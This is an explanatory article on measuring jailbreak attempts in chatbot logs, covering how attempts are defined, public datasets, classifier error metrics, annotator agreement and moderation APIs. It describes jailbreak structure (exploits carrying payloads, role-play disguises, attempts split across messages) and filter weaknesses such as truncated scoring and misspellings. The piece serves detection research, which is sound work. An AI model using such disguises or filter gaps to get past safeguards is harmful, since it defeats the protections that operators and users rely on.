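# Classifiers for Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Chatbot Logs and Their Error Rates

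## Jailbreak attempts, chat logs and the measures of a classifier's error

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Developers train these chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help writing malware, and often add separate filters. A jailbreak attempt is a user message meant to make a chatbot produce what its safety rules forbid, whether or not it succeeds. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, meaning that a person carries it out by writing to the model, and places it among attacks that aim to get around restrictions on a model's output.

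Measuring how often users attempt jailbreaks requires labelling conversations. Public collections alone contain millions of them, far too many to read, so researchers leave most of the labelling to classifiers, programs that assign each text to a class, in this case attempt or not. A positive result is called a flag. Classifiers miss some real attempts and flag some innocent messages, so the flag rate (the share of a log that a classifier flags) can be well above or below the prevalence (the true share of attempts). Measuring these errors requires a definition of an attempt, and published counts use different definitions.

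### Four things often counted as one

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot whose only rule is never to give out the recipe for the ginger cake. The recipe stands in for whatever a real service forbids. A customer who types "Please tell me the ginger cake recipe" makes what researchers call a harmful request, meaning a request for forbidden content. The customer disguises nothing and may not even know of the rule. Another customer asks for a scene from a play in which a baker reads the recipe aloud to an apprentice. This is a jailbreak attempt, because the customer is using the play to get around the rule. If the chatbot writes the scene with the real quantities in it, the jailbreak has succeeded. If it refuses, or writes a scene in which the baker reads out nonsense, the attempt has failed but still counts as an attempt. A customer who types "Your bread is stale and you are a useless machine"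 has used toxic language without asking for anything forbidden.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreak detectors perform over time, divides a jailbreak into an exploit, which tries to get round the rules, and a payload, the forbidden request it carries. In the customer's play, the theatrical frame is the exploit and the recipe is the payload. Many exploits circulate on the web as templates with a gap for the payload. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier collection had marked as jailbreaks, and found 866 reusable exploits with no payload and only 72 with one. Most of the others, 1,036 prompts, were long role-plays written to draw explicit material out of a model. The researchers dropped these because nobody could reuse them with a different payload. That suits a study of reusable templates, but a count of attempts in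 a log should include such prompts, since they still try to get round the rules even if each works for only one forbidden story.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, formalise the distinction between request, attempt and success. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends the jailbreak prompt T(P). The model returns a reply R = M(T(P)). A judge then compares R with P and declares success if the reply fulfils the request. The judge ignores T(P) because the disguise may have changed the wording too much for a comparison. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows P. A log holds only T(P) and R, so whoever labels it has to work out P from the disguised message and guess whether the model would have refused P if the user had asked plainly.

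Toxicity is a matter of wording. Perspective API, a service that scores online comments, defines a toxic comment on its web page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A jailbreak attempt may have none of these qualities. The customer who wants a play, for example, is polite throughout. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a chatbot's reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, or give a harmful answer in neutral language.

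Some studies still conflate these things. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreak prompts in conversation datasets, defines a jailbreak as a successful circumvention of restrictions by means of toxic queries, which merges attempt, success and toxicity. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, sorted 2.2 million conversations by toxicity score alone, with a cut-off of 0.5. They counted a conversation as a failed jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic (73,941 conversations), as a successful one if both sides were toxic (36,288), and as normal otherwise. They deliberately set intent aside because it is hard to measure in real data. Under their rule, the insult to the bakery's chatbot is a failed jailbreak, while the request for a play is a normal conversation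 even if the chatbot provides the recipe. Their main result, that jailbreaks are hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, is therefore about conversations with abusive wording and may not hold for jailbreak attempts.

### Three public logs

Most research on real users draws on a few public logs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-CHAT-1M*, released one million conversations that they gathered from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to any of 25 language models or compare two side by side. Each record holds an identifier, the model's name, the text of both sides in order and a language tag, but no date. It also includes, for every message, the output of OpenAI's moderation API, which scores text for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model without safety-related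 training.

Zheng and colleagues tabulate jailbreak "attempts" and "successes" for several models. They count a conversation as an attempt if the moderation API flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged a reply. They report 15,925 attempts and 13,463 successes for Vicuna-13B, and 368 attempts and 109 successes for GPT-4. Many of the Vicuna "attempts" were probably plain requests, since users have little need of an exploit when a model seldom refuses. The API flagged at least one message in about 5% of all conversations, but Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations it had missed, so they expected the true share to be higher.

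Researchers built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to users who agreed to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. Collection began in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and an early release holds one million conversations with more than 2.5 million exchanges. The records include timestamps, the user's country and state, and a hashed (scrambled) IP address, which lets researchers link conversations from one connection without learning the address itself. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 according to *sharetrawl* (2026), a newer collection of chats that users had shared publicly.

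ToxicChat is far smaller but valuable for its human labels. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled what people typed into an online demonstration of Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023, keeping only the first message of each conversation. Of the 10,166 prompts in the final dataset, 7.10% are labelled toxic and 1.75%, about 178 prompts, are labelled jailbreaking. Lin and colleagues added the jailbreaking label after noticing that some users tried to trick the chatbot into toxic output with text that looked partly harmless. They treated such prompts as a special case of toxicity, so their label is narrower than one covering any attempt to obtain output the rules forbid.

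To save work, Lin and colleagues used Perspective API to filter out 4,668 prompts with very low toxicity scores and labeled them non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this shortcut missed only one toxic prompt in 48. It is riskier for jailbreak attempts, because politely worded ones tend to get low toxicity scores. The 1.75% may therefore be somewhat too low.

### Messages, conversations and users

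A researcher can count the messages in a log that are jailbreak attempts, the conversations that contain at least one, or the users who ever made one, and the three rates can differ greatly. For example, a log might contain 100 users, 500 conversations and 2,000 user messages. One user makes 40 attempts across four conversations, and five others make a single attempt each. Attempts are then 45 of the 2,000 messages (2.25%), they occur in nine of the 500 conversations (1.8%), and six of the 100 users made them (6%). The message rate rises when users persist, since a user who is refused may rephrase the same request ten times, while the user rate counts a persistent user the same as one who tried once.

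In public logs, a "user" is usually an internet address. The 210,479 users of LMSYS-Chat-1M are unique IP addresses, so an office behind one connection counts as one person, and a person with a phone and a laptop may count as two. Attempts split over several messages cause a different problem. If a user pastes an exploit on its own and sends the payload only after the chatbot agrees to play along, a labeler that looks at one message at a time will never evaluate the two together.

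The maker of sharetrawl had language models score the same collection for harmful content of any sort, first by whole conversation and then by single turn, where a turn is one message from either side. The models flagged 6.15% of conversations and 2.98% of turns. A different model did the first screening in each case, so part of the gap may come from the change of model rather than the change of unit. Only 1,173 conversations, about 0.5% of those scored, were labeled "jailbreak", so neither figure is a jailbreak rate. The most common category by far was misinformation.

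### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the text if the score reaches a threshold. The person who runs the classifier chooses the threshold. Lin and colleagues used 0.7 for Perspective API, following the service's recommendation, while Creo and colleagues used 0.5 for their toxicity scores. A toxicity score reflects how abusive the wording is, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the message is a jailbreak attempt.

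Researchers test a classifier on messages whose true labels they know and present the results in a table called a confusion matrix. The invented example below covers 1,000 messages, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts, with the threshold set at 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

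Recall, also called sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of real attempts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%, and specificity is the share it correctly leaves unflagged, 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate and precision both involve the 45 false alarms but divide by different totals, so a classifier that wrongly flags only 5% of other messages can still be wrong in 36% of its flags. The share of wrong flags rises as attempts become rarer.

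F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 leaves out the 855 messages that the classifier correctly left unflagged, and it weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the classifier's purpose.

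Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most easily misleading measure. In the invented example it is 93.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Mu's measurements include a real case, though they concern whether jailbreaks succeeded, not whether they were attempted. Human labelers judged 73 of 330 chatbot replies to be successful jailbreaks. On those replies, one evaluator had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%, figures that fit counts of 55 successes found, 18 missed and 30 false alarms. Calling every reply a failed jailbreak would have given an accuracy of 78%.

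Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The next table takes the same invented 1,000 messages at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Attempts flagged (of 100) | Other messages flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 | 12.5% |
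| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% | 0.63 | 5.9% |

A low threshold catches nearly every attempt but produces many false alarms, while a high one produces few false alarms but misses half of the attempts. The true prevalence is 10% throughout, yet the flag rate ranges from 5.9% to 27.5% depending on the threshold. Two studies that use the same classifier on the same log at different thresholds can therefore report rates almost five times apart without either making a mistake, so a flag rate needs correction before it can be used as an estimate of prevalence.

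A good detector reduces the trade-off between misses and false alarms but doesn't eliminate it. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of labelled data and tested it on later prompts. Its recall was 98.0% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 95.8% at a stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The stricter threshold misses 22 more of every 1,000 attempts but raises 900 fewer false alarms per 100,000 other messages. These recall figures are for reusable exploits from 2023, nearly all from public websites and forums. The same detector at the same threshold could do much worse on a log full of one-off role-plays.

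Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per conversation. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the moderation API flags any message in it. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages and that its errors are independent. An innocent conversation of ten messages then has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of receiving at least one false flag. Long conversations would therefore be counted as unsafe more often than short ones even if all of them were innocent.

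Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because they are among the many conversations that the classifier did not flag and nobody reviews. The usual remedy is to check a random sample of those conversations. For the sharetrawl dataset, a cheap model rejected conversations that looked harmless, and a stronger model then scored 2,000 of the rejected ones and flagged one. The dataset's description gives this as a false-negative rate of 0.05%, but the figure is a share of the rejected conversations. Scaled up to all of them, it implies about 76 misses beside the 14,998 conversations flagged. The false-negative rate in the ordinary sense, the share of conversations that should have been flagged but were not, is therefore about 0.5%. This rate also measures disagreement with another model, since no human had labelled the conversations. Every measure in this section assumes that somebody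 knows which messages are attempts. In practice that knowledge comes from human annotators, whose agreement researchers express as kappa, a coefficient that discounts agreement by chance.

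## Human labels and how far annotators agree

Researchers score a classifier against a gold standard, a set of messages that people have already labelled, but those people often disagree. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat, a collection of prompts to an online Vicuna demonstration, themselves because users' messages can be sensitive and they wanted annotators they could trust. In an initial trial, four researchers labelled the same 720 prompts as toxic or non-toxic, and a prompt counted as toxic if at least three of them labelled it toxic. They agreed on 96.11% of the prompts, and 7.22% counted as toxic. During the trial, they decided to add a label for jailbreaking.

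After the trial, two annotators labeled each prompt. The team discussed every disagreement until they agreed, then ran GPT-4 over the prompts labeled non-toxic to find toxic ones the annotators had missed. They followed the same process for jailbreaking. Lin and colleagues took the final toxicity rate of 7.10%, which was close to the trial's, as a sign of consistency. This is weak evidence, because two annotators can label the same share of prompts as toxic while choosing different prompts. The paper reports no separate agreement figure for the jailbreaking label.

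### Kappa when positives are rare

Two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and its Pₑ is calculated from how often each of them uses each label. If one labels 10% of messages as attempts and the other 20%, chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 74%. Fleiss's kappa is for three or more annotators. Its Pₒ is the average share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, and its Pₑ is calculated from how often the whole group uses each label.

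ToxicChat's trial shows how much the correction matters. If 96.11% is the agreement between two annotators who each call 7.22% of the 720 prompts toxic, their labels must split as follows.

| | B: toxic | B: non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| A: non-toxic | 14 | 654 | 668 |
| Total | 52 | 668 | 720 |

If the 96.11% figure is the agreement between two annotators who each called 7.22% of the prompts toxic, chance agreement is 0.0722² + 0.9278² ≈ 0.866, and kappa is (0.961 − 0.866) ÷ (1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.71. Most of the 96% agreement comes from the 654 prompts that neither annotator called toxic. At least one of them called the other 66 toxic, and they agreed on only 38 of those. Lin and colleagues do not say how they calculated the figure. If all four researchers gave the same label to 96.11% of the prompts, kappa would be higher, roughly 0.81 to 0.85.

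The same raw agreement gives a higher kappa when the two labels are equally common, because less agreement is expected by chance. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a test of moral reasoning and safety in language models, annotators judged whether a small edit to a scenario changed its correct label. The edit did so in half of the 200 cases. Two of the annotators agreed on 96.5% of the cases, for a kappa of 0.93.

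Jailbreak attempts are rarer than toxic prompts. If two annotators each marked 1.75% of prompts as jailbreaking, ToxicChat's final rate, but never marked the same prompt, they would agree on 96.5% of all prompts and have a kappa just below zero. At that rate, a kappa of 0.71 would require 99% agreement.

Some researchers assume that chance agreement is 50%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does this to calculate a kappa of 0.82 from 91% agreement between its authors' labels and those of an automated judge. That is correct if the comparison is with a coin toss. The same assumption would give a kappa of 0.92 instead of 0.71 for ToxicChat's trial.

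Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, and the choice of coefficient can change how reliable the labels appear. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks across languages and media, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 and a Gwet's AC2 of 0.87 for the same set of ratings on an ordered scale. The raters gave identical ratings only 65.7% of the time. AC2 can exceed this raw agreement because it gives partial credit for ratings that are close.

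### Agreement on harm, success and attempts

Annotators agreed less on WildGuardTest, a widely used test set for safety classifiers, than in ToxicChat's trial. To build the set, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WILDGUARD*, 2024) started with 1,725 synthetic prompts, each paired with a chatbot's reply. Three annotators judged whether each prompt was harmful, and whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Fleiss's kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. Annotators can usually recognize a refusal from its wording, but their judgments of harm depend on how the policy defines it.

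Annotators could answer "unsure". The researchers used the majority label as the gold standard and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected by hand every item where its answer differed from the majority label.

Majority voting removes much of the random error in labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agree about 78% of the time. If they err independently, and equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, each is wrong on about 13% of prompts, and a majority vote of three such annotators is wrong on fewer than 5%. Voting does little to correct mistakes that the annotators share, such as those caused by vague instructions about fiction. The GPT-4 check can expose these mistakes only where GPT-4 doesn't make them too.

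WildGuardTest's labels are also about harmfulness, not jailbreaking, and the set includes harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

Studies from 2026 report better agreement, but mostly on whether a jailbreak succeeded. *JailMeter* (2026) had three annotators judge whether replies fully satisfied a malicious request. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), five red-team experts from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, labelled the same ten examples and refined their instructions after comparing results. They then divided 600 replies among themselves, and a second annotator also labelled 20% of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used nine reviewers for its first 40 replies and a single reviewer for the other 819.

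The nine reviewers agreed well on whether a reply was unsafe (0.88), but much less on two judgments that contribute to that verdict, "legitimization" (0.54) and "enablement" (0.63). People can evidently reach the same verdict for different reasons. Annotators labelling jailbreak attempts must similarly judge both whether a message asks for something forbidden and whether it tries to get around the rules.

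Few figures show how far annotators agree on whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt. The clearest comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which built a collection called JailbreakHub from prompts on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Three labelers sorted 200 regular and 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakHub into the two classes.

| Study | Question | Items labelled more than once | Agreement |
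|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Is the prompt harmful? | 1,725 | Fleiss's kappa 0.55 |
| *JailMeter* | Did the jailbreak succeed? | 100 | Fleiss's kappa 0.86 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Did the jailbreak succeed? | 120 | Cohen's kappa 0.80 |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Is the reply unsafe? | 40 | 0.88 (coefficient unnamed) |
| Shen and colleagues | Is the prompt a jailbreak? | 400 | Fleiss's kappa 0.925 |

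The last figure would probably be lower on an ordinary log. Suppose each labeler independently mislabels 1.9% of prompts, whether or not they are jailbreak attempts. Two labelers would then agree on about 96% of a sample in which half the prompts are attempts, which gives a kappa of 0.925. On a log where 1.75% of prompts are attempts, they would still agree on about 96%, but kappa would fall to 0.46, because slightly more than half of the prompts each labeler marked as attempts would not be attempts. Real labelers might do better, since most messages in a log look nothing like a jailbreak prompt.

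Agreement also tends to be higher on items that annotators have discussed. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains students' conversations with ChatGPT, in which annotators labelled each student message by its purpose. After they revised their instructions, kappa for the broad categories was 0.91. It averaged 0.74 when two new annotators labelled the same messages using the final instructions, and 0.58 when all four annotators labelled new messages without further discussion. ToxicChat's annotators resolved all their disagreements, so its final labels give no indication of how often another team would have decided differently.

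### Disagreement about the definition

Shen and colleagues took their original labels from the prompts' sources. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its Reddit, Discord or FlowGPT post had a tag such as "jailbreak", and they counted every prompt on JailbreakChat, a website for such prompts. Their three labelers then agreed almost perfectly on the sample of 400.

Piet and colleagues nevertheless found the JailbreakHub labels too poor for training detectors and relabelled the prompts. They wanted only reusable exploits, which they call universal jailbreaks. A keyword search removed 1,036 of the 2,674 distinct prompts, all of them single-purpose role-plays from the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. A second search, for phrases typical of universal jailbreaks, found 318 candidates, and the researchers read these and confirmed 223. They sorted the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand and kept 715, rejecting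 single-purpose jailbreaks, harmful requests with no exploit, benign or borderline prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt. These counts add up to 938 prompts, although Piet and colleagues also give a total of 900.

Universal jailbreaks make up 35% of the 2,674 prompts. Counting the 1,036 role-plays as well raises the share to 74%, and including the single-purpose jailbreaks among the hand-sorted prompts would raise it further. Much of the gap between the two sets of labels therefore comes from different definitions of a jailbreak. The high kappa means that Shen's labelers shared one definition, which Piet and colleagues did not adopt.

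The source of a conversation can also mislead annotators. Creo and colleagues read samples from several of their conversation collections and found that most of the sampled conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Users were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the chatbot could do, which the researchers thought was likely preparation for a later attempt. Annotators need a rule for whether such preparation counts as a jailbreak attempt.

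*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition of a jailbreak. Its data come from a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients, and its definition includes unprofessional or irrelevant messages that steer the chatbot off its task. For example, asking a patient whether there are any clowns in the family counts as a jailbreak, though few safety rules would forbid an answer.

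Two annotators labelled each of the platform's 2,302 prompts, but Nguyen and colleagues report no kappa. When they examined their detectors' errors, they found doubtful labels in both classes. The annotators had labelled a question about whether a patient was often disoriented as a jailbreak, and "YEH LET'S GET BUSY SON" as benign. The recall figures imply that the test set has only 61 jailbreaks, so each doubtful label among them can move recall by 1.6 percentage points.

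A gap in even a short definition can cause most of the disagreement between annotators. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, two authors judged whether 300 WildChat conversations had completed the user's task, partly completed it or not completed it. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. They disagreed mainly about conversations with no task, such as when a user says "Hi" and the chatbot offers help. One annotator called these completed and the other did not. A sentence in the instructions on how to label conversations without a task could have settled most of these cases.

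### Contestable labels and missing context

New annotators often reject existing labels on difficult prompts. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to select prompts with an estimated probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65 from WildGuardMix, the larger collection that includes WildGuardTest. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning written in the style of a jailbreak. Annotators wrote a sentence on what the user wanted and then rated harm on a four-point scale.

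When the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.55, and the ratings matched the original labels for 72% of prompts. Because Ferrao and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, the 28% mismatch rate is a poor estimate of the rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. However, the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which matter most for counting jailbreak attempts.

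In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) inspected errors that their small safety classifier made on five public benchmarks. Some gold labels looked plainly wrong. A request to find a hit man was labeled safe, and a prompt asking how to "wipe out the competition" was labeled unsafe. Other labels, such as those for first-person accounts of an injury, depended on policy.

Several labels in the Aegis 2.0 benchmark were disputed because annotators had seen whole conversations and labelled them unsafe, but the benchmark contained only fragments, including "Yes, that is the one." A classifier could get such an item right only by luck. The same problem arises in a log when an annotator reads the whole conversation and the classifier receives one message at a time. Annotators can also see too little, as ToxicChat's did when they read only first messages.

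Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that their classifier's true error rates are lower than the measured ones. This is plausible, but they don't count the doubtful labels. They also looked only at cases where the label and the classifier disagreed, so they would have missed wrong labels that matched the classifier's mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, also attributes a substantial fraction of apparent failures to disagreement among annotators, yet it accepts nearly all of its own model's false alarms as real errors.

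One response is to relabel old datasets under a single policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) does this for 32,460 items from nine sources, including ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. Several language models check each item against a common list of 15 categories, and people adjudicate. This removes differences between the old definitions. However, language models then help determine the labels that researchers will use to score language models, and people may never review a mistake that all the models make.

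### How wrong labels distort measured error rates

Errors in the human labels change a classifier's measured error rates even when the classifier is perfect. The table shows how a perfect classifier would score against these labels, on a log where jailbreak attempts are rare and on a balanced benchmark, if annotators missed 10% of attempts and wrongly marked 1% of other messages as attempts.

| | Log: 200 attempts, 10,000 others | Benchmark: 200 attempts, 200 others |
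|---|---|---|
| Real attempts with the right label | 180 | 180 |
| Other messages with the label "attempt" | 100 | 2 |
| Measured recall | 180 of 280 (64%) | 180 of 182 (99%) |
| Measured false-positive rate | 20 of 9,920 (0.2%) | 20 of 218 (9%) |

The perfect classifier seems to miss more than a third of the attempts in the log, because 100 of the 280 messages labeled as attempts are ordinary. It also seems to raise many false alarms on the benchmark, because the 20 attempts that the annotators missed make up a sizeable part of the messages labeled as innocent.

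For an imperfect classifier whose errors are independent of the annotators', the measured recall is

measured recall = w × R + (1 − w) × F

where w is the share of gold-standard attempts that are real, R is the classifier's true recall and F is its true false-positive rate. With a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured recall on the same log is 58%.

Very low false-positive rates are especially sensitive to jailbreak attempts mislabeled as benign. Piet and colleagues took their benign prompts from WildChat and had Mistral, an open language model, answer each one. They read only the 1,200 prompts whose replies OpenAI's moderation API flagged as toxic, and found 54 jailbreaks among them. The remaining 19,650 prompts became the benign set, which may still include attempts that failed against Mistral or drew a harmful reply in neutral words. A false-positive rate of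 0.1% on this set is about 20 flagged prompts, so a dozen unnoticed attempts could account for most of them.

Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the annotators and the classifier both judge by surface wording, both will miss a jailbreak attempt written as a polite role-play, and the classifier's miss will not be counted as an error. In the invented log, a classifier that reproduced all the annotators' mistakes would have a measured recall of 100% but a true recall of 90%. Shared mistakes are more likely when the same people label the training and test data, as with ToxicChat, which Lin and colleagues labelled as one set and then split randomly into two halves.

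## Toxicity scorers and moderation APIs

Researchers without labelled data can label a log cheaply with a classifier trained for another purpose. Three are common in studies of chatbot logs. Perspective API, launched in 2017 by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is an online service that publishers use to moderate comments. Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is a free software library that researchers can run on their own computers. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service for developers. All three score text in fixed categories such as threats or sexual content. None has a category for jailbreak attempts, so they flag an attempt only if its wording fits another category.

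### From text to flag

Perspective API takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1, but no flag, for each attribute the researcher requests. The main attribute is toxicity, and it also offers severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Jigsaw trained the model on user comments from sites such as Wikipedia.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and several of the limits they describe matter for chat logs. Perspective scores each text without the surrounding conversation and reads only the first 501 characters, so a payload at the end of a long role-play prompt may not affect the score. Jigsaw also normalises the scores to a dataset in which half of the texts are toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, the same score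 would mean a chance of about 15% in a log where only 7.1% of prompts are toxic, as in ToxicChat.

Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately raised false alarms on African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Perspective's scores also vary by language, and one insult scored 0.10 in Hindi but 0.97 in English. A difference in flag rates between two countries may therefore reflect the scorer rather than the users.

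Detoxify works in a similar way. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, it offers three models, each trained on data from one of Jigsaw's public competitions for classifying comments. The multilingual model covers seven languages. The labels in the competition data resemble Perspective's attributes. Unitary's page for one of the models, *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists them as toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. Hartmann and colleagues note Unitary's warning that the models score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A user who swears about a programming bug may thus score higher than one who politely tries to manipulate the chatbot. WildChat's creators ran Detoxify alongside OpenAI's endpoint.

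OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns both a score and a yes-or-no verdict for each category of undesired content, and it flags the text if any verdict is yes. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the original version in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They took a small GPT model and replaced its output layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks, one per category. Each network converts the model's internal representation of the text into a score. Five categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three covered severe cases: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence.

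The training data combined public text, synthetic examples and real traffic from OpenAI's services. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled traffic fit any of the eight labels, so Markov and colleagues mostly had people label texts that the current model scored highly or classified with low confidence.

Markov and colleagues checked how much a flag depends on a few words. They deleted words from training texts as long as the model's score stayed at 0.8 or above. On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. A model like this is good at finding an offensive phrase in a long text, but many jailbreak attempts contain no such phrase. They also found that the model performed poorly on misspellings and on words with spaces between their letters.

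### ToxicChat's test in 2023

In the best-known test of these tools on real chatbot prompts, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran four of them on half of ToxicChat. HateBERT and ToxDectRoberta are research models trained on Reddit posts and tweets respectively. The last column gives the share of jailbreak prompts that each tool flagged as toxic. The counts are inferred from the percentages, which fit a test set with 86 jailbreak prompts.

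| Tool | Precision on toxicity | Recall on toxicity | Jailbreak prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% (9 of 86) |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% (1 of 86) |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% (52 of 86) |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% (7 of 86) |

Perspective's high precision is based on very few flagged prompts. Its figures are consistent with 11 flagged prompts, ten of them toxic, in a test half containing about 366 toxic prompts. OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 51 prompts, 43 of them correctly. The estimate of the endpoint's recall on jailbreak prompts is also imprecise because there were only 86 of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 19%.

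HateBERT appears to be the best at finding jailbreak prompts only because it flags most prompts of any kind. About 7% of the test prompts are toxic, so flagging prompts at random would give a precision of about 7%, slightly above HateBERT's 6.3%. With that precision and a recall of 77.3%, HateBERT must have flagged nearly nine in ten prompts. It flagged only 60.5% of the jailbreak prompts, so it was less likely to flag a jailbreak prompt than an ordinary one.

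Part of the low recall comes from the choice of threshold. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) retested OpenAI's endpoint on ToxicChat, using each prompt's highest category score and setting their own thresholds. Only 14.9% of toxic prompts scored above 0.5. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts caught 39% of toxic ones, and one that wrongly flagged 10% caught 86%. At the looser threshold, about 60% of flags would be false alarms.

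Hu and colleagues do not report results for jailbreak prompts separately, but their counts set a lower limit on how many each threshold caught. Of the 362 toxic prompts, 91 were jailbreak prompts. The looser threshold caught 312 toxic prompts and missed 50, so it caught at least 41 of the 91 jailbreak prompts, or 45%. The stricter threshold caught 141 toxic prompts and may have caught no jailbreak prompts, since 271 of the toxic prompts were of other kinds.

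The same endpoint did much better on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it caught 82% of the toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to ToxicChat's larger share of ambiguous prompts. Recall measured on one log may therefore be a poor estimate of recall on another, even when both come from the same website.

Perspective's results also depend on how researchers use its scores. *GradSafe* (2024) used the highest of six Perspective attribute scores, which caught 14.8% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts with a precision of 61.4%. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, another moderation API, caught 63.4% with a precision of 55.9%. These figures are for toxic prompts of all kinds.

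### What the training data changed

To find out why the tools did so badly, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, RoBERTa-base, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. They repeated each run five times and averaged the results.

| Training data | Precision on toxicity | Recall on toxicity | Jailbreak prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 22.6% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
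| Film reviews | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
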